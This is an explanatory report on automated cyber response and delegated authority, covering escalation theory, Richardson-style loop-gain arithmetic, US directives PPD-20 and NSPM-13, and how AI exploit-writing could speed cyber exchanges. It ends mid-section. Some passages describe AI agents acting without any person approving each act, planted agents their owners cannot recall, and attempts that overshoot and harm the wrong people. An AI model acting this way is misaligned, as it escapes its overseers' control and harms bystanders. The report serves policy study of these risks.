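# Automated cyber response and the delegation of authority to machines

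## What automated cyber response and delegated authority are

Automated cyber response means letting software act against a network intrusion without a person approving each action. The software might block traffic from one address or disconnect a whole factory from the internet. In principle, it could also reach outside the defended network and disable a machine in another country. Delegated authority is a much older practice in which someone with the power to order an operation, such as a head of government, lets a minister or commander order it instead. Both shorten the time between noticing an attack and responding to it by leaving someone out of the decision.

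Few people mind software that blocks a suspicious address. The worry is that one state's software could respond to an intrusion by disrupting machines in another state, and the other state's software could respond to that. The exchange could go through several rounds before any leader had heard of the first. How realistic this scenario is depends partly on the points in handling an intrusion at which people still make decisions.

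### One intrusion from start to finish

Suppose someone phones an electricity company's help desk, claims to be an engineer who has lost his phone, and talks the clerk into resetting his password. Calls of this kind opened 11 per cent of the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). The intruder logs in, and nobody at the company has decided how to respond because nobody knows he is there.

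Detection comes next, and software does most of it. Sensors on laptops and servers record what programs and users do, and raise an alert when the behaviour looks wrong. This check takes a fraction of a second, but an intruder may have been inside for a long time before doing anything that triggers an alert. In Mandiant's cases, the median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, and the median espionage intrusion for 122 days. In 48 per cent of cases, the first warning came from outside the organisation. Responding faster to an alert makes little difference when a spy has already been reading the company's mail for months.

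Then someone has to decide whether the alert is real and how serious it is, which security staff call triage. Traditionally an analyst reads the alert and checks whether the engineer really is logging in from a hotel. That takes minutes if the queue is short and hours if it is long. Companies increasingly let software rank the queue or close the easy cases, partly because criminals now move faster. Groups that specialise in breaking in often pass their access to a second group that does the damage. Mandiant put the median time before this hand-off at more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. The second figure is less dramatic than it sounds, since the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original break-in, and Mandiant elsewhere says only that the hand-off "sometimes" takes less than 30 seconds. Still, a minor alert may have become a major one by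 the time an analyst reads it.

Containment means stopping an intruder from going further. Software can lock an engineer's account or take his laptop off the network in seconds, and many companies allow it to, because a mistake disrupts only one engineer's work for an hour. A manager decides whether to disconnect a control room, probably after several phone calls, because a mistake could cause the disruption the attacker wanted. Companies seem to decide what to delegate based more on how much harm a mistake would do than on how hard the judgement is.

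The last step, which is optional and usually does not happen, is to shut down the rented server abroad from which the intruder has been sending commands. The company generally may not do this itself, since many countries treat hack-back (breaking into an attacker's systems in return) as a crime. A military command or an intelligence agency might do it, with approval from above. This step takes weeks or months rather than seconds. Investigators have to work out who is behind the server, which may belong to an innocent third party, and operators have to find a way in. Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, cite an estimate that gathering intelligence on a target can require a hundred times the time and resources of the operation itself.

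### Who approves, and what acts

People in this field describe the human role by its position relative to "the loop", the cycle in which a system detects something, acts and observes the result. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before the system takes it, as when the manager agrees to disconnect the control room. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, but a person watches and can stop or reverse the action, as when the analyst sees that the laptop has gone offline and can restore it. With a human out of the loop, the system runs without anyone taking part in its actions, as a filter that discards hostile traffic normally does.

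The middle category, in which a person can interrupt the software, deserves some suspicion because the person may not have enough time to do so. If the software acts and the adversary's software reacts within two seconds, the person on the loop is effectively out of the loop.

People debating "delegation" in cyber operations tend to conflate pre-delegation with machine delegation. In pre-delegation, a person gives another person permission in advance. The standard American example is NSPM-13, the classified 2018 memorandum under which President Trump let the secretary of defence approve some cyber operations that had previously needed a White House decision. In machine delegation, a person lets software act without approving each action. For example, a commander can switch on automatic blocking across a base's network, which doesn't require a presidential memorandum.

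A general with pre-delegated authority still exercises judgement. He knows from the news that a summit begins on Thursday, can telephone the minister if the case looks odd, and can decide to do nothing. Software applies the conditions its makers and operators gave it, or, if it is an AI agent, pursues the task it was given, and it takes no account of anything nobody thought to include. Automation also saves more time. Pre-delegation can remove days of meetings, but the response still depends on a person who has to be awake to make the decision.

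Both can be present at once. A commander who holds approval authority under a memorandum like NSPM-13 might turn an operation against a foreign network over to one of the AI agents that the US Army is building. The president would have approved a class of operations, perhaps months earlier, and the commander would have approved the mission, but the software would choose which machine to target and when. No person would have decided on the specific act that the other state experiences.

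US weapons policy gives little guidance on delegating cyber response to machines. Directive 3000.09, the main US rule on autonomous weapons, covers systems that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", a definition quoted in the Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*. The Department of Defense excluded autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities from the 2023 version. Before that revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the existing version already exempted cyber weapons from the senior review required for other autonomous weapons. It also noted that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the department's policy. Other laws and orders still bind cyber operators.

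### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

The usual vocabulary for how conflicts grow comes from a RAND study of the US Air Force's problems that predates most concern about AI agents. *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008) defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Thresholds therefore depend on the participants' perceptions, and the two sides may not share the same one.

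Deliberate escalation is the simple case, in which a state knows, at least roughly, that it is crossing a line and thinks it worth doing. The 2015 attack on Ukrainian power companies, which investigators attribute to Russia, cut off about 225,000 customers for several hours and was the first known cyber operation against a state's power grid. Its planners almost certainly knew that it went beyond routine cyber activity.

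In inadvertent escalation, a state acts deliberately but does not intend to cross the other side's threshold. RAND's leading historical case is the advance of UN forces into North Korea in 1950, which brought China into the war after Beijing had signalled its intention too subtly for Washington to grasp. The obvious cyber candidate is access that one state plants in another's infrastructure for possible later use, such as the Russian malware that came to light in American critical infrastructure in 2018. The intruder may think of this as ordinary spying, but the same access could be used for sabotage, so a power station's owner who finds it may conclude that an attack has begun. No such escalation followed in 2018, so the case illustrates how this could happen but does not prove that it does.

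Accidental escalation starts with an event that no leader intended. In August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake, the Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the next night, and the exchange helped bring on the Blitz. RAND also includes cases where forces act on purpose but against their leaders' wishes, whether through confusion or defiance. NotPetya, malware that struck Ukraine in 2017 and spread to companies around the world at an estimated cost of $10 billion, is a plausible cyber example if its makers lost control of it, though they may not have.

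Each kind of escalation has a different remedy. Deterrence works only on deliberate escalation, because people can't be deterred from a choice they don't know they are making. Inadvertent escalation calls for each side to make its thresholds clear, and accidental escalation calls for training, discipline and good rules of engagement. These remedies can conflict. RAND warned that measures to deter an enemy may make accidents more likely. A defence that strikes back automatically could well have this effect.

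Automated response also fits the categories badly. Suppose a commander deliberately switches on a system, and it works as designed but, because of a forged address, disables a hospital server in a country that had nothing to do with the attack. The activation was deliberate, the choice of victim was accidental, and the offence to the other state was inadvertent. RAND allowed for mixtures like this, but it also called it almost axiomatic that "weapons do not escalate; rather, people escalate with weapons". That was fair in 2008, and it is still true in the sense that a person switched the system on, but its meaning is less clear when that person learns of the strike only afterwards.

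### The record of restraint

So far, states have mostly kept cyber exchanges from escalating. *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists, 2001–11* (Valeriano and Maness, 2014) sought to replace speculation about cyberwar with a count of what rival states had done to each other. Their later analysis of the data, *Avoiding Escalation in Cyberspace*, found that 78 per cent of the recorded actions drew no counterstrike. Seventeen drew a cyber response, only two of which were more severe than the original action, and seven drew a conventional response. The dataset has since grown to 429 incidents between 2000 and 2020, as described in *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023). *The Cyber Escalation Fallacy* (Erica Lonergan, 2022) cites the hard case of North Korea, which has carried out major cyberattacks on South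 Korea at least four times, none of which led to war.

These figures need careful interpretation. The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* classifies 61 per cent of the incidents in the enlarged dataset as espionage, which states rarely answer with force in any domain. Replies that stayed secret would also be missing from the data. Even so, neither point easily explains why no cyber exchange has grown into a war.

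Valeriano and Maness credit emerging norms and restraint between states that know how exposed they are. Borghard and Lonergan put more weight on the limits of the tools. A state that wants to retaliate forcefully may have no access to a suitable target when it needs it, and one software update can end access that took months to build. The damage is usually modest and often reversible. They compare a hypothetical attack on the grid with Hurricane Sandy, which cut power to over 8.5 million people; the extended outages caused about 50 deaths in the United States. Using a tool generally reveals it, and the state may lose a source of intelligence as a result. Because the harm is limited, leaders also see little reason to respond with military force.

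The record so far does not guarantee what will happen next. War on the Rocks describes the disagreement as partly between doubters, who rely on that record, and worriers, who expect worse because of the structure of cyberspace. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, think both can be right. Cyber operations may relieve pressure in quieter times but become destabilising in an acute crisis, when war already seems likely and striking early is tempting. The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues against the worriers that few wars have begun without policymakers' authorisation. That is a serious point, though in past wars people, rather than machines, did nearly all the firing.

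Some of the restraint did not depend on people having time to decide. A retaliatory blackout of a few hours does the same modest damage whether a colonel or a program ordered it. But Borghard and Lonergan also argue that exchanges pause because states need time to rebuild access and establish who attacked. These pauses give leaders "breathing space" to consider alternatives, calm down and explain themselves to the other side. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, takes up an older proposition that cyber conflict moves at network speed tactically but more slowly at the operational and strategic levels. The argument about pauses looks vulnerable to automation, because the pauses would shrink if AI sped up those slower levels.

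Some evidence suggests that it might. *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Operations*, a literature review that relies largely on abstracts, describes a prototype by two Israeli researchers that produced working exploits for fourteen published software flaws, many of them in fifteen to thirty minutes and for about a dollar each. However, published flaws are among the easier ones to exploit. Attacking a power station's custom control system still takes months of intelligence work, and the experiment did not show a way to shorten that work.

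Reluctance to expose a good tool by using it is a different sort of restraint, because someone has to weigh the loss, either when the attack comes or when writing the software's rules. Doing nothing, the most common response in the data, may be the form of restraint most easily lost through automation. Officials who are busy, unsure or divided can end up doing nothing by default, but a system built to respond has no such tendency unless its designers add one. The dataset's key variables cover who did what to whom, by what method and how severely, but not how long anyone took to decide on a response or how many proposed responses were dropped in discussion.

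## How automated responses could escalate without anyone deciding to

The case that automation could produce a conflict nobody chose rests on five premises:

1. Some cyberattacks do their damage before a person can review them.
2. Defenders therefore let software respond without asking anyone.
3. Some of those responses disrupt systems belonging to the other side.
4. The other side's software classifies the disruption as an attack and responds in turn.
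5. The exchange becomes serious before any leader can stop it.

If all five premises hold, two states could be damaging each other's power grids while both heads of government were asleep. None of the premises is absurd, but the argument fails if any one of them is false. The weakest seems to be the claim that responses reach the other side, since most software that defends networks never acts outside the network it protects.

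### Where the argument comes from

The economist Thomas Schelling described the basic mechanism in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in a chapter on the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who is also holding one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the householder might shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and knowing this gives the burglar a reason to shoot first. They can end up in a gunfight that neither wants, because shooting first is an advantage and there is no time to talk. Schelling was writing about bombers and missiles, which people still had to launch.

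In *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace* (2012), Herbert Lin examined this problem in computer networks. He was particularly concerned about a "chain reaction" in which each side's actions feed the other's until the conflict reaches a level that neither had contemplated. In his example, one nation does something minor to show displeasure and expects a minor reply. The other nation sees a major provocation and replies accordingly. The first thinks this reply is wildly out of proportion and escalates. Lin doubted that nuclear theory could simply be applied to such cases. A nuclear explosion is an unmistakable threshold, but an intrusion may be spying, sabotage or crime, and far more people can carry one out.

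Lin's nations are run by people, who can at least ask each other what an action meant. In *When Speed Kills* (2019), an article about lethal autonomous weapons, the political scientist Michael Horowitz examines what happens when states give up some human control. He sees part of the danger arising well before any shooting starts. A state that fears losing to a faster opponent has a reason to reduce human control in peacetime. In a crisis, it may also have a reason to strike early, because it expects to do badly in a fast war that the other side begins.

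Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, popularised the term "flash war" for a conflict that automated systems could escalate without anyone deciding to. He took it from the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices down and back up within minutes. Scharre argued that a stock exchange can suspend trading when its members' programs go wrong, but nobody has the authority to halt two armies in the same way.

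### The arithmetic of an exchange

Whether an exchange grows or fades is partly a mathematical question, and Lewis Fry Richardson worked out the simplest version of it between the world wars. Richardson was an English meteorologist and a Quaker, and he wanted to understand arms races. He wrote:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two states' levels of armament, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's weapons, while a and b measure how strongly expense and fatigue hold it back. The constants g and h stand for grievances, which would lead a state to arm even if its rival had no weapons. When ab is greater than kl, restraint outweighs reaction and each state settles at a fixed level. When kl is greater, armaments grow without limit.

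Richardson said that his equations merely described what people would do if they did not stop to think. That seriously limits them as a model of statesmen, but much less as a model of software with standing instructions to respond to any attack.

For a cyber exchange, x and y can represent the severity of what each side is doing to the other. The ratio kl/ab is then the loop gain, the factor by which severity changes in one full round of action and reply, and Richardson's condition for stability amounts to saying that the loop gain must be below one. Suppose one state's software disrupts something with a severity of 1, and each side answers at 1.2 times whatever it has just received. The first reply has a severity of 1.2 and the reply to that has a severity of 1.44, so the loop gain is 1.44. After six rounds the severity is 8.9, and after seven it is 12.8. Small changes in how one side answers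 make a large difference:

| One side answers at | The other answers at | Loop gain | Severity after 7 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 12.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At thirty seconds a round, the tenfold growth in the top row takes under four minutes. With the same gain but one round a day, it takes a week, which leaves time for several phone calls and probably an emergency meeting of the UN Security Council. Automation matters here because it shortens each round, whether or not it also makes the replies harsher.

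One reason to take the 1.2 seriously is that no one can measure the severity of a cyberattack to within 20 per cent. Suppose both governments have set their software to do as much harm as they have suffered. If each side's damage estimates run 20 per cent high, both will do 1.2 times the harm they suffered while believing that they are being fair. Lin gives some reasons to expect high estimates: the damage from a cyberattack may stay unclear for a considerable time, officials feel pressure to "do something", and people with little information may assume the worst. The two sides may also disagree about when an attack began. A state that finds hostile code in its network may date the attack from the day the intruder planted it, while the intruder thinks that nothing hostile has happened until it activates the code. Software could also underestimate the damage, in which case the exchange fades.

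Human beings seem to have kept the loop gain low. Valeriano and Maness's figures imply that states respond only 22 per cent of the time. Even if each response is 1.2 times as severe as the attack it answers, the average reply is about 0.26, and two such states have a loop gain of roughly 0.07, the product of their average replies. Later work by Valeriano and others, which Borghard and Lonergan quote, found that most of the escalation that did occur was tit-for-tat, "within one step of the original incident". At the same severity, the gain would exceed one only if both sides answered more than five attacks in six. States don't respond that often, but a system built to respond might. Even where the average gain is low, it can rise for short periods.

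The gain is also unlikely to be constant. War on the Rocks sorts the arguments about cyber escalation into amplifiers, which produce positive feedback, and dampeners, which produce negative feedback. One dampener is tacit bargaining, which limits what rivals are willing to try. The balance between the two may shift over time if Healey and Jervis (2020) are right that cyber operations are stabilising in quiet periods and destabilising in acute crises. Software tuned in a calm year could therefore have a gain below one that rises above one in a crisis.

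### Caps, delays and false alarms

If the example ran for an hour at thirty seconds a round, it would go through 120 rounds and reach a severity of about ten billion billion. In a real exchange, one side would run out of targets, tools or working computers long before that. Every real exchange therefore has a limit, and the useful questions are how high it is and whether anyone chose it.

A government can cap escalation by forbidding its software to exceed a certain severity. If both sides set the limit at three times the original disruption, the exchange reaches it after about three rounds, and each side then hits the other at level 3 indefinitely because the limit doesn't restrict duration. Ending the exchange also requires a limit on how many times the software may reply before a person reviews the situation, which is one form of circuit breaker. Either limit works even if only one side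 adopts it. If Blue never goes above 3, Red's replies, at 1.2 times the severity of Blue's, can't go above 3.6. If Blue stops after two replies, Red's software has no further attacks to answer.

Delay slows an exchange without changing how strongly each side responds to the other. The slower side sets the pace, so if Red's software answers in thirty seconds and Blue waits a day for a minister to decide, each round takes about a day. A state can therefore slow an exchange on its own, provided it can bear whatever the other side does in the meantime. That condition matters most when an attack is still under way, which is the case people worry about. This is also why a government might prefer to delay its counterattacks but keep its blocking automatic.

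False alarms play the same role as grievances in Richardson's model. If the gain is above one, a single mistaken response can start an exchange with no attack behind it. If the gain is below one, the effects of each mistake fade, but they can still accumulate. Suppose one side answers with 1.2 times the disruption it receives and the other with 0.8 times, for a combined gain of 0.96, and one side's software mistakenly makes a small unprovoked disruption in every round. Each mistake sets off a chain of replies that takes about seventeen rounds to fall by half, so the chains overlap. The exchange is technically stable but would still be very disruptive, because that side's activity climbs towards 25 times the size of a single mistake. If both sides answer at 0.8, it levels off at under three times.

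### Fast attacks call for fast blocking

Attacks move too fast for people to respond mainly in their last stage. Malicious code can wipe a disk in seconds, but the intruder may have spent months getting to it. Lohn says attackers may have to stay below certain speeds to avoid detection. He also doubts that AI will help much with the steps that are already fast, because scanning a network takes only moments and a large neural network is slow by digital standards. AI may help more with work that is slow today, such as finding software flaws or writing patches.

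When an attack moves in seconds, the defender has to block it in seconds, but retaliation can wait. Wiping an enemy's server does not restore a disk that has already been erased, and it will do the enemy just as much harm the next morning. The need for speed therefore supports automating the responses least likely to escalate, such as blocking, but gives little support to automating those most likely to, such as retaliation.

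An awkward case falls in between, when the attack is still running and the quickest way to end it is to disable the machine directing it, such as a foreign server flooding a bank with traffic. Lin distinguishes neutralising an attack from imposing costs on the attacker, though people often call both "active defence", and warns that the attacker may well see an attempt to impose costs as an offensive act. The server's owner probably can't tell which of the two has happened.

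The US military's public statements about automation are also more modest than the argument requires. In Pentagon testimony to Congress in April, Sutton (2026) said that AI would let the department "economize and automate cyber activities in lower risk areas" and move its people to more specialised work. Those areas presumably exclude retaliation against a foreign power. Lohn thinks commanders might want superhuman reliability before delegating such decisions, because they now reserve many of them for experts even when their junior staff are perfectly reliable.

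Rivalry could overcome this caution. A government that believes its adversary is letting AI make operational decisions may feel that it has to do the same, and Lohn suspects that this fear could speed up delegation more than actual advances in AI capabilities. As in Horowitz's argument about weapons, this could happen even if the adversary has delegated nothing. Since each side keeps its arrangements secret, a mistaken belief could last for years.

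### Most automated responses stay inside the defender's network

When a company's software blocks an address or locks an account, the intruder loses some access but his own systems are undamaged. The response factor is close to zero, which keeps the loop gain close to zero however aggressive the other side's software is. The aggressive side could still attack repeatedly, but that would be a campaign or a malfunction on its part, not an exchange.

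This seems to defeat the argument as it applies to ordinary network defence. But a response confined to the defender's own network can still make a crisis worse. Lin describes a state that runs more thorough security scans because tension is rising. The scans find code that a rival planted long before and that routine scans missed. The rival has done nothing new, but officials see a cluster of intrusions just when war looks likely and fear that an attack is coming.

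Examining the code may not reassure the defenders, since its owner can often turn a spying tool into a sabotage tool by sending it an update. Lohn suggests that defenders who capture an AI agent could question it in an isolated system to find out what it would have done, but he expects that attackers could usually update such an agent easily. If the defenders remove the code, the rival loses sight of them just when it most wants to know what they intend. These problems could lead frightened officials to make a bad decision, but would not produce an exchange that runs without people.

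A true machine loop would require both states to let software act on foreign systems at the same time. The line between network defence and action abroad is partly a matter of law and definition, but a government could allow such action with a single order, which might well be secret. The chance that both states allow it at once is near zero today because of policy, and no technical barrier prevents it.

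The receiving side's software would then have to detect the disruption, classify it as an attack and identify the attacker. This is difficult. Lin points out that attacks arrive constantly, many of them from criminals or bored teenagers, and that a state's attempt to send a signal by cyberattack may go unrecognised. A modest disruption from an unfamiliar address would probably be treated like any other nuisance, and the loop would end there. If the software identified the wrong attacker, its response would hit a third country. Lin uses the term catalytic escalation for cases where someone deliberately causes such a mistake to get two other parties to fight.

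Some replies come from people whom neither government controls, and limits written into a government's own software do not restrain them. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, patriotic hackers in each country attacked the other's websites, mostly by defacing them or flooding them with traffic. The damage was trivial, but Lin notes that in a tense period an adversary may mistake such attacks for official policy.

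### Cyber operations are slow to prepare

Even if both states have allowed automatic responses abroad and their systems have correctly identified each other, they may lack tools that work against each other. A missile works on almost any target in range, but a cyber tool often works only on the particular system it was designed for. Borghard and Lonergan give the example of WannaCry, malware that caused billions of dollars of damage in 2017. Almost all the machines it affected were running one version of Windows, and it did nothing to computers with more recent systems. An attack on something like a power station also takes months of intelligence work.

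The tools also become obsolete quickly. General Paul Nakasone, then the head of US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that the command's capabilities "rarely last 6 months", and contrasted them with guided bombs, which stay useful for years. Using a tool also tends to reveal it, so each round of an exchange uses up something that takes months to replace. If each side has three usable ways into the other's important systems, the exchange in the example above stops after three rounds, when severity has tripled. With seven, severity would grow nearly thirteenfold before the exchange stopped. How much access the two sides have built up may matter more than how quickly they can use it.

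The 2026 war between Iran and the US and Israel offers some evidence. Iran had experienced hackers and strong reasons to retaliate, but it achieved little with them at first. Restraint may explain why it held back against the United States, where a lethal cyberattack could have increased public support for the war, but it does not explain much about Israel, with which Iran was already exchanging missiles. Aybars Tuncdogan, writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that cyber retaliation works more like espionage than firepower, and that Iran had to do much of the groundwork after the war had begun, against defenders who were expecting it.

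The same war also supplies the best reply to the objection that cyber operations are slow, which is that the slow part is the preparation. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff called Cyber Command one of the operation's "first movers", as Breaking Defense (2026) reported, and Tuncdogan says that the United States and Israel had spent years building access inside Iran. The effects can be very quick for a state that has prepared, and well-prepared states are the most likely to connect their stored access to an automated system. Between two such states, the opening rounds could be fast and the later ones slow, which would limit how far the exchange goes and put most of the danger at the start.

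A state that has no prepared access can still attack quickly if it isn't particular about the target. Lohn observes that an attacker who only wants to cause havoc in a region can go after the police station, the dam, the electric grid and the fire department all at once, and expect at least one to be vulnerable. Lin similarly says that an attacker who lacks intelligence about his targets can only strike broadly and bluntly. If an automated system had to respond at once and had no access to the military network attacking it, the easiest targets might be hospitals and town councils. A government would be more likely to regard an attack on those as an escalation than the loss of a few military servers.

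### What AI exploit-writing would change

If AI systems can find flaws and write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) on demand, a state no longer needs to store as many. Lohn thinks attackers would then have less reason to plant destructive code in foreign infrastructure during peacetime, because they could expect to make tools when they needed them. That would help in one respect, since a nervous defender would have less planted code to find in a crisis. But making exploits on demand would also remove one of the things that ends an exchange. In the arithmetic above, the attacker would have as many ways in as the software could produce in the time available, instead of three.

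How far this goes depends on the parts of an operation that don't involve writing code. Lohn points out that a campaign stays slow if any stage of it does. Tuncdogan's example of a team trying to disrupt an enemy munitions plant suggests which stages might stay slow. The team studies the plant's suppliers and job advertisements, breaks into something on the edge of the network, discovers that the production machines are elsewhere, and goes back to studying. Some of the computers have no outside connection, so the team may need a human agent to reach them. Sometimes the team has to wait until the plant installs a flawed component. An AI agent could read every job advertisement in an afternoon, but it couldn't make the plant install that component any sooner.

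The effect is therefore likely to be uneven. Ordinary office systems, connected to the internet and running common software, could become available as targets in minutes, while the best-protected military and industrial systems might still take months. Defenders would have the same tools. Faster patching makes an attacker's existing exploits stop working sooner, and an exchange in which both sides are rapidly repairing their systems could end quickly. Whether attackers or defenders gain more is unsettled, and Lohn declines to give a single answer.

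Another effect is easier to predict. Any one cyberattack may fail, so an attacker who can make many attempts in the same hour can be more confident that at least one will work. Lohn notes that this also makes it more likely that the attempts together will do too much damage or harm the wrong people. A system ordered to achieve a given effect could regularly overshoot if it didn't wait to see whether one attempt had worked before making the next. Automation would then raise the response factor as well as shorten the round. Lohn also expects AI to struggle to judge how people on the other side will react, particularly if its training data reflect the attacker's culture rather than the target's, so it might not recognise that it had overshot.

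### Whether a leader could stop it

Even a leader who is told in time may fail to stop an exchange. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe one reason in a short piece of fiction about drone fleets. During negotiations, governments show toughness by tightening their red lines and coding them directly into the drones. One violation triggers an automatic response, which crosses a more serious red line on the other side and triggers another counterattack. The leaders would like to reverse the process, but backing down looks weak to their own voters. The story proves nothing, and it concerns drones rather than malware, but its political detail is believable. An automatic system lets a leader commit to retaliating without having to carry it out personally, and a public commitment is awkward to withdraw when the time comes to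 act on it.

Lin describes practical obstacles to a ceasefire. Leaders who want one have to reach each other over electronic channels that the conflict may have made unreliable. Each also needs to know that the other has stopped. The obvious way to check is to look inside the other's networks, but doing so may resemble preparation for another attack. Criminals will keep breaking into systems throughout, and either side may blame the other for those break-ins.

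A ceasefire would probably also require each state to deactivate the code it had planted in the other's systems. To do that, it would have to know where all the code was or be able to send it an instruction to stop. This is especially difficult with AI agents. Lohn points out that part of their appeal is that they could choose their own actions inside a network with no connection to the outside. The state that planted such an agent may therefore be unable to call it off. Lin thought that the need to disarm such code might rule out fully autonomous offensive agents.

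## Who may authorise a cyber operation

Two states can damage each other's networks with software only if someone in each government has allowed that software to act abroad. Directives, memoranda and statutes determine who has that power, and several important ones are secret. This section starts with the American documents because Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, leaked one of them in full in 2013.

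### Obama's directive of 2012

President Obama approved Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) in October 2012. The National Security Archive at George Washington University hosts the White House text, titled *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*. The directive's categories depend mainly on whose computers an activity touches and what it does to them. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

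| Category | Meaning in PPD-20 | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Network defence | Protecting a system with its owner's consent, without breaking into anyone else's | An air base blocks a hostile address |
| Cyber collection | Secretly entering a system to gather intelligence | A spy agency reads a foreign ministry's mail |
| Defensive cyber effects operation | Disrupting something outside US government networks to stop an imminent threat or a current attack | Cyber Command disables a foreign server that is flooding a bank with traffic |
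| Nonintrusive defensive countermeasure | A defensive effects operation that breaks into nothing and does the minimum needed | The government has the traffic diverted with the network owner's permission |
| Offensive cyber effects operation | Any other disruption outside US government networks | A foreign radar station loses power |

Obama's PPD-20 exempted network defence from its approval rules, so software that blocked traffic or isolated machines inside its owner's network needed only the owner's permission.

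For everything else, the president had to give specific approval if an operation was "reasonably likely" to have significant consequences. These included deaths, major damage to property, serious diplomatic or economic harm to the United States, and "significant responsive actions" against it. An operation likely to provoke serious retaliation therefore needed the president's approval even if the operation itself would do little damage. No other published American document comes as close to a rule against unapproved escalation. Its weakness was that the head of the agency planning the operation judged whether retaliation was likely, which is the judgement people get wrong in inadvertent escalation.

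Obama also told agencies to get the consent of any country where they expected an operation to have effects. The exceptions were military action that the president had approved, self-defence with notification afterwards, and cases where the president waived the requirement. Governments rarely agree to the disruption of their own computers, so outside war and self-defence, even a trivial operation to disrupt a system on an adversary's territory would have needed the president's approval.

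Agencies had to consult one another, including the State Department and the CIA's chief of station in the country concerned. If they disagreed, the question went to a working group, then to a committee of officials from the interested departments, then to those departments' deputy heads, and if necessary to their heads. These officials had to weigh the risk of retaliation, the possible loss of intelligence, the stability of the internet and the precedent an operation would set. Planners also had to make "all reasonable efforts" to identify the adversary and the owners of the computers involved. Obama wanted each policy decision to be broad enough to guide later proposals of the same kind, which should have made the process quicker over time.

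### Acting before the president can

PPD-20 allowed an Emergency Cyber Action against threats that required an immediate response. The secretary of defence, or another agency head with the right authority, could order one under procedures that the president had approved. The official first had to determine that the action was necessary in self-defence, to prevent imminent loss of life or damage with a lasting national impact, and that ordinary defences would not work in time. The action had to be non-lethal and no larger than the threat required, and the official had to report it to the president as soon as feasible.

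The action also had to be reasonably likely *not* to have significant consequences, the condition that matters most for escalation. The secretary could therefore act alone to stop an attack on the power grid if he expected the other side not to retaliate, but if he expected serious retaliation, he still had to reach the president. The emergency power replaced only the presidential approvals that an agency needed for reasons other than significant consequences, such as effects inside the United States.

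None of these procedures works at machine speed. A cabinet secretary needs at least several minutes to consider whether the action is necessary, proportionate and unlikely to provoke anyone. The emergency power suits an attack that lasts for hours, such as a flood of traffic against the banks.

PPD-20 kept fewer decisions in the White House than its reputation suggests. Obama told agencies to draft standing procedures for responding to persistent hostile activity, which they could apply without asking him each time once he had approved them. The responses had to be the minimum needed and unlikely to have significant consequences. Commanders could also use cyber operations as part of a military action he had already approved. He asked for proposals on "levels of delegation", including for responding to a debilitating attack on the country or the internet. Pre-delegation was thus at least an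 aim of official policy six years before Trump's memorandum made it well known.

### Trump's memorandum of 2018

In August 2018 President Trump replaced PPD-20 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), whose text is still classified. Most of what anyone can safely say about it comes from one sentence reported by MeriTalk. In March 2020 the Pentagon's general counsel said that the memorandum "allows for the delegation of well-defined authorities to the Secretary of Defense" for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace.

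The authority goes to a named official, it has limits, and its purpose is speed. The words "allows for" suggest that the president still has to delegate each authority, perhaps adversary by adversary, though this may read too much into a lawyer's phrasing. The sentence leaves out what the limits are, how long a delegation lasts, and whether the secretary may pass the authority down to the head of Cyber Command.

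Grant Schneider, then the federal government's chief information security officer, called the new process "far more streamlined" but said that agencies still deliberated together, according to WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded 'operational success,' Federal CISO says*. John Bolton, the national security adviser, who like Schneider was promoting the policy, boasted that the administration's hands were no longer tied.

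Congress had trouble obtaining the memorandum. The leaders of the House Armed Services Committee, from both parties, wrote to the president in February 2019 to request it. After months without receiving it, they put a demand for it into that year's defence bill. Jim Langevin, a Democratic member of the committee, said that the administration took more than 17 months to produce the documents. After reading the memorandum, he said he was "more confident that the necessary checks are in place". His statement is decent evidence that the checks are adequate, since he had spent a year complaining, but he could not disclose what they were.

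Press reports go further than the general counsel did. PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering "Unprecedented" Authorities for Military Cyber Operations* describes NSPM-13 as letting both the Pentagon and Cyber Command start operations without White House approval. Cyber Command reportedly knocked a Russian troll farm offline around the 2018 midterm elections. No public official document links that operation to the memorandum, though the timing would fit its being the first result.

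### What Congress added

Two sections of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, which Trump signed in the same month as NSPM-13, made delegation easier. One of them, section 1632, classes clandestine military activity in cyberspace as a "traditional military activity". American law requires the president to sign a written finding for a covert action but exempts traditional military activities. The Pentagon could now carry out a secret cyber operation without lawyers objecting that it was a covert action and needed a finding.

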